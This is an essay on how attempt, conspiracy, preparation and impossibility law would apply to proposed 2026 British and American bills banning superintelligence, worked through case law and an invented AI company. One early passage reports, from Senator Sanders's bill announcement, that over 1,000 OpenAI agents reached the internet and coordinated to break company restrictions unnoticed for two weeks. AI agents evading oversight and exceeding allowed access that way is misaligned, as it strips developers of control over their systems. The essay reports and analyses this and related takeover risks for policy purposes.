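# Attempt, conspiracy and preparation liability for developing superintelligence

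## Crimes that are complete before the harm occurs

Criminal law mostly deals with harm that has already happened, such as a death, a theft or a fire. A smaller part deals with people who have taken steps towards a harm that has not yet happened. Lawyers call these crimes inchoate offences, and the usual list is attempt, conspiracy and solicitation. Legislatures often go further and make particular early steps, such as carrying burglar's tools, crimes in their own right.

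These rules matter for artificial intelligence because lawmakers in Britain and the United States introduced bills in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, meaning an AI system far beyond human ability across most tasks. No developer is known to have built one, so a ban has to apply to earlier acts, such as agreeing on a project, raising money, ordering chips, running experiments or training a model. Legislators must decide which of these acts should be crimes and what mental state each crime should require.

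### Why a ban has to act early

Most criminal laws can be enforced after the harm occurs. After a murder, the police, courts and prisons are still there to punish the killer. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think this would not be true of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, starts from the claim in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques leads to human extinction. The paper then considers what governments should do if the chance were "only" 10 per cent, and recommends postponing the technology, possibly for decades. If the paper is anywhere near right about the danger, a trial after superintelligence is built would achieve very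 little.

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British draft written and published by the campaign group ControlAI, covers AI systems that can seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, which it lists as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. If the law applied only once such a system was finished, the police would have to arrest its makers when the system could already defeat them.

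For most crimes, the penalty for the finished offence already deters people in advance. But this depends on the offender expecting that a court will still function afterwards and will treat them as a criminal. A developer who thinks the system will be safe probably expects gratitude, or at least a very strong bargaining position. One who thinks it will be catastrophic has no reason to fear a court, because on the supporters' own premises none would be left.

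Completion may also be hard to detect. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement of the American bill by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. By the sponsors' account, OpenAI needed nearly two weeks to discover it. Nobody calls those agents superintelligent, but a law triggered by completion depends on somebody noticing the completion in time, and in this account the developer was slow to notice a much smaller event.

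The case for punishing people before any harm occurs depends on the premise that superintelligence is dangerous. Someone who thinks it can be controlled will see early punishment as harmful, with no offsetting benefit. Even if the premise is true, the earlier liability begins, the more it applies to people who would have given up, failed, or built something harmless.

### Conduct, state of mind and the five forms of early liability

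Nearly every serious crime requires both conduct (the *actus reus*) and a mental state that accompanies it (the *mens rea*). If two customers leave a café with other people's umbrellas, one by mistake and the other because she preferred it to her own, only the second is a thief, even though their conduct is identical. The mental states that matter most here are intention and recklessness (consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk).

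A burglary at a jeweller's shop is enough to show the main forms of early liability.

A person is guilty of an attempt if they intend to commit a crime and go far enough towards committing it. If a man is levering open a jeweller's back door to steal from the shop and runs when the alarm sounds, he is guilty of attempted burglary even though he has stolen nothing. The conduct required varies by country. In England and Wales, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, requires a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the criminal purpose.

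Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. Suppose two friends in a pub agree to break into a shop on Saturday. In England the offence is complete when they agree, even if the police arrest them before they leave the pub. Many American statutes also require an overt act, which is a step taken to carry out the agreement, such as hiring a van.

Solicitation needs only one guilty person. If a woman offers a locksmith money to open a jeweller's safe, she commits the crime by asking, even if he refuses and calls the police. English law now covers this conduct under the Serious Crime Act 2007, as encouraging or assisting crime.

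Complicity is liability for helping or encouraging a crime that another person commits. A neighbour who lends burglars a ladder, knowing what it is for, is guilty of the burglary too if they use it to get in. Complicity is not strictly an inchoate offence, because the helper's guilt depends on somebody else's crime. If the burglars never set out, the neighbour is ordinarily not liable as an accomplice. Complicity is therefore poorly suited to a ban meant to stop the main crime from ever being completed, unless the law makes some earlier step a crime in its own right.

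A preparatory offence punishes early conduct directly, whether or not the conduct amounts to an attempt. In English law, for example, a person who is away from home and carrying a crowbar for use in a burglary commits the offence of going equipped under the Theft Act 1968, even if he has not yet chosen a building.

The mental state matters more in all of these offences than in a finished crime, because the conduct alone, such as owning a crowbar or lending a ladder, is often innocent. The law is especially strict about intention for attempt. In England, a person can commit murder while intending only serious injury, but attempted murder requires an intention to kill. This strictness would help a developer who accepted a risk of producing a superintelligence but did not want one, because recklessness about the result is ordinarily not enough for an attempt.

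The main offence in ControlAI's draft bill has two branches. The first covers a person who intentionally engages in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to facilitate its development. The second covers a person who engages in activities with "reckless disregard" of the risk of doing either, a phrase the draft extends to some people who never gave the risk proper thought. Although the bill reads as a ban on a product, a person can commit the offence under either branch even if no superintelligence ever exists.

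### The statement of October 2025

The bills followed a public appeal. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do the work safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the accompanying definition of superintelligence, AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and lists a varied group of first signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former White House adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*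 later reported more than 50,000 signatures. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. The statement did not define "development" or specify who should be held responsible for it, and a criminal statute would have to do both.

### The British and American bills

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (the UK bill) in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel told the House that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and elsewhere urged Parliament to treat it as a national security threat "while we still have time to act".

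The bill is unlikely to succeed. It is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher rather than the government, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. On the day it was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but remained open to narrower measures on national security risks. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to reconsider. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

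Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, continued to raise the subject in the autumn. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported Lake's plans for a speech on 26 October, and Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported a debate led by Lake on 18 November. However, a general debate does not advance a bill, and no second reading or vote had been reported as of early December 2026.

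Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the US bill) on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate). It would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the October statement proposed a prohibition that could be lifted under certain conditions. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had its staff and rules in place. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run.

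ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quoted President Trump as saying that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". There is no reported vote on this bill either. If it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses.

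The US bill gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence, and the wording of the first changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction in Congress. The September summary that accompanied the announcement, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan, the introduced text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet the summary's definition, but "beats" and "most" set a higher bar. The second definition, which is close in spirit to the British one, covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

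The choice of definition matters for early liability, even though no system exists to measure, because it determines what the accused must have intended. A founder who wants to build an AI that is better than people at most mental work intends what the first American definition describes. It is much less clear that the founder intends a system able to defeat the army and the police, so a British prosecutor might well have to rely on recklessness instead. Both bills also restrict some work on precursors, meaning the resources, capabilities and research aims that bring superintelligence closer, and both make individuals liable to long prison terms.

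### An invented company

This example uses a fictional company, with numbers invented to be easy to work with. The company operates in a country where developing superintelligence is a crime, and English and American rules can each be applied to the same facts. Its project has seven stages.

| Stage | What the company does | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The founders agree in writing to build a superintelligence and raise money for it | $5 billion |
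| 2 | They order specialised AI chips | 100,000 chips |
| 3 | Staff run scaling experiments, small training runs that show how performance grows with computing power | 40 runs averaging 10^21 operations |
| 4 | Researchers find an algorithm that halves the computing needed for a given result | A factor of 2 |
| 5 | The company carries out a pilot run | 3 × 10^24 operations |
| 6 | It plans the main training run | 10^27 operations over 120 days |
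| 7 | AI agents take over the design of the successor system | No fixed size |

Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 chips perform about 10^20. At that rate, the main run's 10^27 operations take 10^7 seconds, which is 116 days of uninterrupted work, or about 120 with a few days lost.

Almost all of the computing happens in stage 6. The 40 scaling experiments total 4 × 10^22 operations, which the full set of chips could complete in under seven minutes. The pilot run would take them a little over eight hours and amounts to 0.3 per cent of the main run. It falls below the US bill's 10^25 threshold for the pause, which the main run exceeds a hundredfold. The stage 4 algorithm may use hardly any computing, yet it is worth as much to the project as a second set of 100,000 chips.

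The stages fall in nearly the reverse order when ranked by how clearly they show intention. The clearest evidence of what the founders want is the paper they sign at stage 1, before any technical work begins. Any large AI developer working on a lawful product could also carry out stages 2 to 5. If the founders had written that they meant to build the best office assistant on the market, the chip order, the experiments and the pilot run could all look exactly the same, and a prosecutor would have to prove their purpose with other evidence.

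## Deciding when work on a training run becomes an attempt

Suppose a legislature passed a one-sentence ban: "No person may develop a superintelligence." If "develop" covers all work towards a superintelligence, the staff running scaling experiments at stage 3 are already committing the finished crime, and a prosecutor would not need the law of attempt. If it means bringing a superintelligence into existence, nobody commits the crime until one exists. Courts tend to read an unclear criminal statute in favour of the accused, so a drafter should expect the narrower reading. Under that reading, stages 1 to 6 are lawful unless they amount to an inchoate offence such as attempt.

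In England and Wales, the law of attempt would apply automatically, because section 1 of the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 covers almost every offence serious enough for a jury trial. Most American states also have a general attempt statute, but the federal government does not. In *United States v. Jackson* (1977), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, could uphold convictions for attempted bank robbery because the bank robbery statute itself punishes anyone who "attempts to take" the money. If Congress left similar words out of a ban on superintelligence, federal prosecutors could not charge an attempt. The US bill does have an attempt clause. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, anyone who attempts to violate or get round the ban faces up to 20 years in prison.

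### Wanting a superintelligence and merely expecting one

The founders' signed paper shows the intent that an attempt requires. Other developers would be harder to convict. For example, a chief executive might want to make an office assistant but think there is a 30 per cent chance that the main run will produce a superintelligence instead. She would be reckless at most, so under the ordinary law she would not be guilty of an attempt.

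A developer who sets out to build an office assistant is in a worse legal position the more confident she is that the training run will produce a superintelligence. An English jury may infer that she intended that result if she knew it was virtually certain. The Model Penal Code's attempt section, which the Second Circuit reproduced in full, also covers a person who acts in the belief that the act will cause the forbidden result "without further conduct on his part". Under that clause, she is guilty if she starts a fully automated run believing it will certainly produce a superintelligence, even if she regrets that result. But the clause applies only when she has nothing left to do. Before then, the Code requires a course of conduct "planned to culminate" in the crime, and hers does not qualify because she planned to build an office assistant.

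Hawaii's legislators closed most of this gap. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Part I. Criminal Attempt*, a substantial step counts if it is part of a course of conduct "intended or known to cause" the result. A ban could copy those words, but they would still not cover the executive who puts the chance of that result at 30 per cent. She is probably the more realistic defendant, since developers cannot predict with much confidence what a model of a new size will be able to do. Covering her would require a recklessness offence, like the second branch of the UK bill.

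The founders' intent is clear, so whether they are guilty of an attempt depends on how far the project has gone. Courts and legislatures have used several tests to decide this, and under the strictest, the company could finish nearly all its work before its conduct became an attempt.

### The last act

In *R v Eagleton*, an English case of 1855, a baker had contracted to supply bread to the poor of a parish and delivered underweight loaves. He had claimed credit for the bread, but the parish had not yet paid him. The judges held that he had attempted to obtain money by false pretences, because he had done the last thing that depended on him. Lawyers took from the case a rule that an attempt begins only with the accused's last act.

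This rule would be close to useless against the company, because the police might have to wait until almost the end of the project. More work follows each of stages 1 to 5. Starting the main run could be a last act if the machines then ran untouched for 120 days, but engineers normally have to replace failed hardware and adjust settings during a large run. The founders also plan a further stage, in which AI agents design the successor system.

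### Dangerous proximity

American courts placed the start of an attempt somewhat earlier. *Commonwealth v. Peaslee* (1901), from the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, involved a carriage painter in debt who had insured the contents of his workshop for more than they were worth. He laid out wood shavings, boxes and open cans of turpentine, with a slow-burning candle on a shelf about six feet away. He offered an employee $25, then $50, to light it, but the employee refused. Later the two drove towards the building, and a quarter of a mile away Peaslee said he had changed his mind and turned back.

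Oliver Wendell Holmes, then the state's chief justice, wrote that preparation can amount to an attempt if it comes very near to the crime, and that how near it must come is a question of degree. Merely collecting the materials would be too remote. If Peaslee had meant to light the candle himself, the prosecution would have had to show that he intended to do it without much delay, at a time and place where he could. The court set the conviction aside because the indictment had left out the offer to the employee, but Holmes had no doubt that a properly drawn charge could have succeeded.

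Holmes added that the required nearness may vary with the fear a crime arouses. The treatise chapter *§ 27.06 Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts* similarly says that the more serious the crime, the earlier the conduct the law should reach. A prosecutor who believed that superintelligence could kill everyone would cite this to argue that even the pilot run is near enough. But under Holmes's test, as the Second Circuit summarised it, a court weighs the probability of the crime along with its gravity. A trial judge would have to decide how likely the project was to work and how bad the result would have been. People who have studied the subject for years disagree about both questions, and a criminal trial is a poor place to settle them.

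It is better for the legislature to define an attempt in advance, as Massachusetts did for arson. By 1933 the state had a statute that broadly defined an attempt to burn a building. In *Commonwealth v. Mehales*, the court applied it to a man who had not finished his preparations and planned to strike the match later. He relied on *Peaslee* and lost, because the new definition had replaced the narrower one.

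The clearest example of how much conduct can fall short of an attempt under the proximity test is *People v. Rizzo* (1927), decided by the New York Court of Appeals. Charles Rizzo and three other men, two of them armed, set out by car to rob a man carrying a payroll of about $1,200. They looked for him at the bank and then at several building sites, relying on Rizzo to point him out. Two police officers followed them and arrested all four when Rizzo jumped out and ran into a building. The man with the payroll was not there, and the four had never found him.

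The judges accepted that Rizzo meant to commit robbery but reversed his conviction. They held that an act counts as an attempt only if, in all reasonable probability, the crime would have happened without the interruption. They compared the gang to burglars searching the streets for a building without knowing where it is. The other three men had not appealed, so their convictions stood, and the court could only suggest that the district attorney take their cases to the governor.

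If nobody yet knows a method that produces a superintelligence, a company running experiments to find one is in much the same position as the burglars hunting for a building or the robbers looking for the payroll man. Under Rizzo, it could have the money, the chips and a signed statement that it intended to build a superintelligence, and still not be guilty of an attempt.

### More than merely preparatory

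The English test is supposed to lie between mere preparation and the last act. Section 1 of the 1981 Act gives no examples of what counts as an attempt, so judges have had to draw the line case by case. Three decisions from the 1990s show roughly where they put it.

In *R v Jones* (1990), a man bought several guns, sawed down the barrel of one, disguised himself, got into a romantic rival's car and pointed the loaded shotgun at him. The victim grabbed the gun and escaped. Jones argued that he still had to release the safety catch, put his finger on the trigger and pull it. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for attempted murder because climbing into the car and aiming the gun went beyond the preparatory acts of buying, shortening and loading it.

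*R v Campbell* (1991) had the opposite outcome. The police had been watching a post office because they expected a robbery, and they arrested Campbell about a yard from the door. He had an imitation gun and a threatening note. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not entered the place where he could commit the robbery.

*R v Geddes* (1996) is harder to accept. LawTeacher's *R v Geddes* (2018) reports that Gary Geddes was found in the toilets of a school with which he had no connection. As he left, he threw away a rucksack containing a knife, rope and masking tape. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's *R v Gary William Geddes (1996)*, the Court of Appeal held that the rucksack's contents and his trespass were not enough for an attempt. He had not approached any pupil.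 The court distinguished trying to commit an offence from only getting ready, or getting into position, to commit it.

Stages 1 to 4 look like getting ready. An English court would probably treat the chips much as the court in Jones treated his guns, and the experiments and the algorithm as part of equipping the company for the job. The pilot run is more arguably an attempt, because the company is training a model by the method it means to use in the main run, but a defence barrister would call it a rehearsal. Once the main run has started, the company is trying to commit the offence in any ordinary sense of "trying".

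### The substantial step

The drafters of the Model Penal Code thought that tests of this kind made the police wait too long, so they focused on what the accused had already done rather than what remained to be done. The steps already taken can be substantial even if major ones remain, provided that they strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. According to the treatise chapter *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, the premise is that someone who acts on such a purpose is dangerous enough to justify intervention even if the crime is not yet close.

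On 14 June 1976, the would-be robbers in Jackson drove to a bank in Brooklyn with a sawn-off shotgun, masks and handcuffs for the manager. They arrived too late to catch the manager opening up, so they went to eat, came back, and then drove to Coney Island to recruit another man. Back at the bank, they covered their number plate with cardboard and sent people in to look at the cameras and the cash. They then postponed the robbery for a week because there were customers inside.

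Vanessa Hodges had proposed the robbery. Later that week the police arrested her for a different one, and she told the FBI about the plan. The three men still went to the bank, where they circled and parked nearby until they noticed the agents and fled. Nobody had threatened a cashier on either day. The trial judge said it was a close question whether the men's conduct amounted to attempts, but found them guilty of two, and the Second Circuit affirmed. Either scouting the bank or carrying the equipment could have been enough on its own.

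The facts differ from Rizzo's because these robbers knew where the bank was. Still, armed men spent a morning driving around in both cases, and only these robbers were found guilty. Campbell, who was a yard from the post office with a gun and a note, would probably have been convicted in Brooklyn.

The Code lists conduct that can qualify as a substantial step if it strongly corroborates the purpose:

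- lying in wait for the victim, or searching for or following them
- enticing the victim to the place chosen for the crime
- scouting that place
- unlawfully entering a building, vehicle or enclosure where the crime is to happen
- possessing materials specially designed for the crime, or with no lawful purpose in the circumstances
- possessing, collecting or making materials at or near the scene, again with no lawful purpose
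- soliciting an innocent agent to carry out part of the crime

Searching for the victim is on the list, so Rizzo would probably have lost under the Code. The drafters evidently had robbers and kidnappers in mind, and AI chips fit the list badly because they are not specially designed for superintelligence and have many lawful uses. But the list is not exhaustive, and scaling experiments resemble scouting because the company is finding out whether the job can be done and what it will take. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, has cited rulings that scouting a target and collecting the tools can together be a substantial step. A prosecutor would have a good argument at stage 3, with the chips installed, 40 experiments completed and the founders' paper in evidence.

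Whether work on a training run counts as a substantial step depends on the court. In *People v. Lehnert*, a Colorado case, the judges read the state's statute to mean that any conduct strongly corroborating the defendant's purpose is a substantial step. Federal juries in California, where many AI developers are based, are given a much stricter test. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction *9.4 Attempted Bank Robbery (18 U.S.C. § 2113)* requires acts that "unequivocally demonstrate that the crime will take place" unless independent circumstances interrupt it. Scaling experiments could hardly demonstrate that, because a company runs them to find out whether its method will work. If Congress wants a single national rule, it has to define the substantial step in the ban itself.

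A prosecutor also could not safely charge the 40 experiments as 40 attempts. The Second Circuit accepted two counts in Jackson because the robbers had made two separate trips a week apart, and it warned the government against dividing a single crime into parts and punishing each one.

### The six stages under each test

The table assumes that the prosecution has proved the founders' intent and that "develop" means bringing a superintelligence into existence. Stage 6 has two rows because planning the main run is very different from starting it. The entries are estimates because no court has applied any of these tests to AI training.

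| Stage | Last act | Dangerous proximity | More than merely preparatory | Substantial step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement and $5 billion | No | No | No | Unlikely |
| 2. Order for 100,000 chips | No | No | No | Arguable |
| 3. 40 scaling experiments | No | No | No | Likely |
| 4. Algorithm that halves the computing | No | No | Unlikely | Likely |
| 5. Pilot run | No | Unlikely | Arguable | Yes, though doubtful in California's federal courts |
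| 6. Main run planned but not started | No | Arguable if the method is known to work | Arguable | Yes, on most readings |
| 6. Main run under way | Only if staff have nothing left to do | Likely if the method is known to work | Likely | Yes |

The case for attempt is weakest at Stage 1, even with the signed paper, because the substantial step must be conduct that corroborates the purpose, and raising money is far from training anything. Conspiracy fits that stage much better.

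The police could probably act during the scaling experiments under the substantial step test, but under Rizzo they might have to wait for the main run to begin, and prosecutors might then have to prove that it would have worked.

### Why the share of computing is a poor guide

If a legislator replaced these tests with a numerical threshold, so that a project became an attempt when the company had done, say, a tenth of the computing, the company would commit no offence until the twelfth day of the main run. The threshold would be less vague, because training is unusually easy to measure. But the 40 experiments come to only 0.004 per cent of the main run's operations, and the pilot to 0.3 per cent, so by this measure of proximity the project would have barely started at the end of stage 5.

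That would be a mistake, because the small runs may settle whether the large one works. If the experiments show performance rising steadily with computing power, and the pilot lands where the curve predicted, most of the remaining 99.7 per cent is a matter of electricity and patience. In the terms of Rizzo, the experiments are how the company finds the payroll man. If they show that the method fails, the company could carry on to day 108 of the main run, with 90 per cent of the computing done, and be no nearer to a superintelligence than before. (In England it could still be guilty, since the 1981 Act allows a conviction for attempting the impossible.)

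The percentage also changes for reasons unrelated to danger. If the founders use the stage 4 algorithm to cut the main run from 10^27 operations to 5 × 10^26, the pilot's share doubles to 0.6 per cent although nobody has run anything new. If they instead make the main run ten times as large as planned, the share falls to 0.03 per cent, so using compute less efficiently would make the company look more innocent.

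The number of operations used in training does not show how close a particular project is to succeeding. A court would learn more from the company's own forecasts, the technical problems its staff still regarded as unsolved, and whether the chips, data and money for the main run were in place. This evidence is harder to use than a count of operations. Scaling curves predict some general measures of performance well but particular abilities much less reliably, so both sides would call experts. A threshold based on operations, such as the US bill's 10^25, is still a sensible trigger for a licence or a pause, because a regulator needs a line that companies can check in advance.

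### When the same run makes a lawful product

The company may have a good answer to all of this, which is that it sells software. It could sell both the pilot model and the model from the main run as office assistants, whereas a robber usually has no legitimate use for the mask and the handcuffs.

This answer would have been very hard to rebut under one older English test. *Davey v Lee* (1968) adopted a definition of attempt that required an act that "cannot reasonably be regarded as having any other purpose" than the specific crime, and almost any training run can reasonably be regarded as having another purpose. The Model Penal Code's drafters rejected a similar rule, that the conduct must by itself reveal the criminal purpose. Under the Code, the conduct must corroborate the purpose, but the prosecution can prove the purpose with other evidence, including the paper from stage 1.

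Knowing the plan also helps a court to classify the conduct. A textbook update from Oxford University Press (2018) quotes a New Zealand ruling that clear intent does not turn mere preparation into an attempt, but that a judge who knows the plan can say with more certainty which of the two an act is. A pilot run could have many purposes, so a court could classify it much more easily if a written plan described it as the final check before a superintelligence run.

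A lawful purpose does not cancel an unlawful one. If the founders want both a product and a superintelligence, they intend a superintelligence. If the founders had signed nothing, prosecutors would have to look for choices that the product does not explain. Suppose the company's forecasts show that a run of 10^26 operations would make the assistant as good as customers need, but the main run is ten times that size. Prosecutors would ask what the extra computation was for. The company could answer that it wanted a better product. That may well be true, and a jury with a reasonable doubt about intent has to acquit.

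A company's public ambition to build superintelligence is weaker evidence of intent than it looks. Meta set up a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and a company called Safe Superintelligence was founded the year before. Both names suggest a goal, but "superintelligence" may mean something much looser in a name than in a statute. If a ban passed, companies would probably soon rename things and write fewer candid memos. Attempt law would then work best against the developers who were most open about what they were doing.

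### The Law Commission's offence of criminal preparation

England came fairly close to changing its general law. In 2007 the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform for England and Wales, published a consultation paper on conspiracy and attempts. The Commission thought decisions such as Geddes had read the 1981 Act too narrowly, partly because the word "attempt" suggests someone about to finish. It proposed replacing the existing offence with two. Attempt would cover only last acts, much as in Eagleton. A new offence of criminal preparation would cover earlier acts that were part of carrying out the plan, and carry the same maximum penalty.

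The Commission dropped the proposal in its 2009 report because too few of the people it consulted supported it. Critics doubted that the courts were getting enough cases wrong to justify replacing one offence with two, and expected new arguments over the border between them. This was a reasonable judgment for ordinary crime, because men like Geddes are rare and the police can often charge them with something else, such as carrying a knife.

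The new offence would have helped a prosecutor of the example company less than its name suggests. It might have covered the pilot run and the final preparations for the main run, as part of carrying out the plan. It probably would not have covered ordering chips or running early experiments, because the Commission did not mean to punish every kind of preparation, and the offence still required intent to commit the full crime. To cover those earlier stages in England, Parliament would have to name the conduct it wants to forbid and make it a separate precursor offence.

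## Judging two defences: the project could not succeed, and the developer stopped

Suppose the company starts its main training run and prosecutors charge the founders with attempting to develop a superintelligence. The founders' paper proves their intent, and the run has gone far enough to count as an attempt. The founders may still argue that the project could never have worked, which lawyers call impossibility, or that they gave it up, which American lawyers call renunciation.

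The founders may mean several things by "impossible". They may claim that nobody can build a superintelligence with present methods, however large the training run (factual impossibility). They may claim that their own method was too absurd to worry anyone (inherent impossibility). Or they may claim that the system they planned would have fallen outside the ban's definition of superintelligence even if it had worked perfectly (legal impossibility).

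### When present methods cannot work

Under section 1(2) of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, a person can be guilty of an attempt even if the facts make the full offence impossible. Under section 1(3), a court judges the person's intention on the facts as he believed them to be.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, misapplied these provisions at first. In *Anderton v Ryan* (1985), Mrs Ryan had bought a cheap video recorder, believing it was stolen. The court had to assume it was not, and a majority held that she was not guilty of attempting to handle stolen goods. In their view, she had made an ordinary purchase, and her belief alone did not make it a criminal attempt.

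The House of Lords reversed itself a year later in *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986). A man named Desai had offered Shivpuri £1,000 to receive a suitcase of drugs in England and pass on the contents. Shivpuri was arrested at Southall station, where he had gone to deliver a package. He admitted believing the drugs were heroin or cannabis, but tests showed that the powder was snuff or something like it. The Lords upheld his convictions for attempt.

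Lord Bridge, who had written one of the majority speeches in *Anderton*, now said that the decision was wrong. He reasoned that every failed attempt looks innocent if one ignores what the person was trying to do. For example, whether a man who stabs a bolster in a bed is guilty of attempted murder depends on whether he believes it is his enemy. Lord Bridge also regretted overlooking a passage in which the Law Commission had accepted that the new rule would cover some silly cases, such as a man who takes his own umbrella while meaning to steal someone else's. The Commission had trusted that nobody would prosecute such cases.

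Under this rule, the founders cannot defend themselves by arguing that present methods cannot work. If they start the main run intending it to produce a superintelligence, they are attempting the crime, even if the run produces only a mediocre office assistant after 120 days. The court also has to measure their progress against the plan as they imagined it, because they could not have come close to completing a crime that was impossible.

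English law used to allow impossibility as a defence to conspiracy. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Nock* (1978), the defendants had agreed to make cocaine by a method that could not produce any, and the House of Lords quashed their convictions. In the 1981 Act, Parliament removed this defence for conspiracies to commit crimes. If the founders agreed on a method that cannot produce a superintelligence, they could no longer rely on *Nock*.

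The Model Penal Code leads to the same result, because a court applying it judges an attempt under "the circumstances as he believes them to be". In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), the Third Circuit applied this approach to a federal statute. Prosecutors had charged the defendants with attempting and conspiring to steal trade secrets about the cancer drug Taxol. The defendants wanted to see the unredacted documents from a June 1997 meeting so they could argue that the documents contained no real secrets. The court held that they had no right to the documents for that purpose, because their guilt depended on what they had believed the documents to be.

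To reach this result, the Third Circuit had to avoid following its own precedent. In 1973 it had ruled in favour of a prisoner accused of attempting to smuggle letters without the warden's knowledge, because the warden had known about the letters. By 1998 no other federal appeals court still recognised this defence, and the judges in *Hsu* conceded that the distinction between factual and legal impossibility was mostly a matter of wording. They decided the case by asking what Congress wanted from the trade secrets statute. The Sixth Circuit later followed them in another trade secrets case, according to the Department of Justice's brief in *Yang v. United States*. A court could ask the same question about a ban on superintelligence, but it would be simpler for Congress to exclude the defence in the ban's text.

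*Hsu* also suggests a practical reason for rejecting the impossibility defence. The judges noted that if impossibility were a defence, the government would have to use real trade secrets in undercover operations and reveal them to the suspected thieves. With the same defence in a superintelligence trial, the prosecution would have to prove that the company's method worked, and its experts would have to explain in court how to build what the law bans.

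Impossibility can still matter indirectly. An engineer who joined the project for the salary and thinks superintelligence is impossible does not intend to produce it. Evidence that the method could not work is also relevant in a court that uses the dangerous proximity test from *Rizzo*.

### When the method is absurd

Read literally, the English statute would make a man guilty of an attempt if he buried a games console inside a stone circle at midsummer, sincerely believing that it would become a superintelligence. In practice, he would have to rely on prosecutors choosing not to charge him.

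Other legal systems have explicit rules for a defendant whose attempt could not succeed. Under section 5.05(2) of the Model Penal Code, the judge must convict him of a less serious offence if his conduct is so "inherently unlikely" to lead to a crime that neither it nor he presents a public danger that justifies the normal grading. In extreme cases the judge may dismiss the prosecution. Under section 23(3) of the German Criminal Code, the court may reduce the penalty or impose none if the defendant failed, through gross ignorance, to see that his attempt could never succeed. Article 22 of the *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* has a similar test, but a defendant who meets it receives no penalty.

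These rules would not help the company, even if scientists later proved that its method could never have come close to superintelligence. Under the American rule, a judge would consider the founders as well as the method, and people with $5 billion and 100,000 chips could switch to a better method. Under the German rule, the founders would have to show gross ignorance, which is hard when respected researchers share their belief. They would also have to explain why they had told investors the opposite.

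### When the planned system falls outside the definition

The company's best argument is that it never aimed at what the law prohibits. Suppose the founders' paper had described a system better than people at nearly all mental work, but with no ability to break into networks, deceive officials or design weapons. It could hardly defeat or get round the authorities, so it would fall outside the definition in ControlAI's draft. Section 1(3) of the 1981 Act would not help the prosecution, because even if the facts had been as the founders believed, they would have built something lawful.

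This would be true even if the founders thought they were breaking the law. A person who wrongly believes that Parliament has banned chatbots, and builds one in secret, has not attempted any crime.

For this argument to work, it would not be enough for the founders to promise that their system would be obedient, because the British definition depends on what the system can do. If they expected it to be able to outwit the police on request, they intended a superintelligence. If they knew what the system would be able to do but wrongly concluded that the definition did not cover it, they made a mistake of law, which is ordinarily no excuse.

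The argument is much weaker under the US bill, which, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, would prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence.

This argument is a denial of intent, although lawyers classify it as impossibility. The founders do not have to prove it, because the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they wanted a system of the prohibited kind.

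### What experts thought in late 2026

Experts disagree about whether present methods can reach superintelligence, and the more alarming forecasts gained prominence in November 2026. Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that some experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop.

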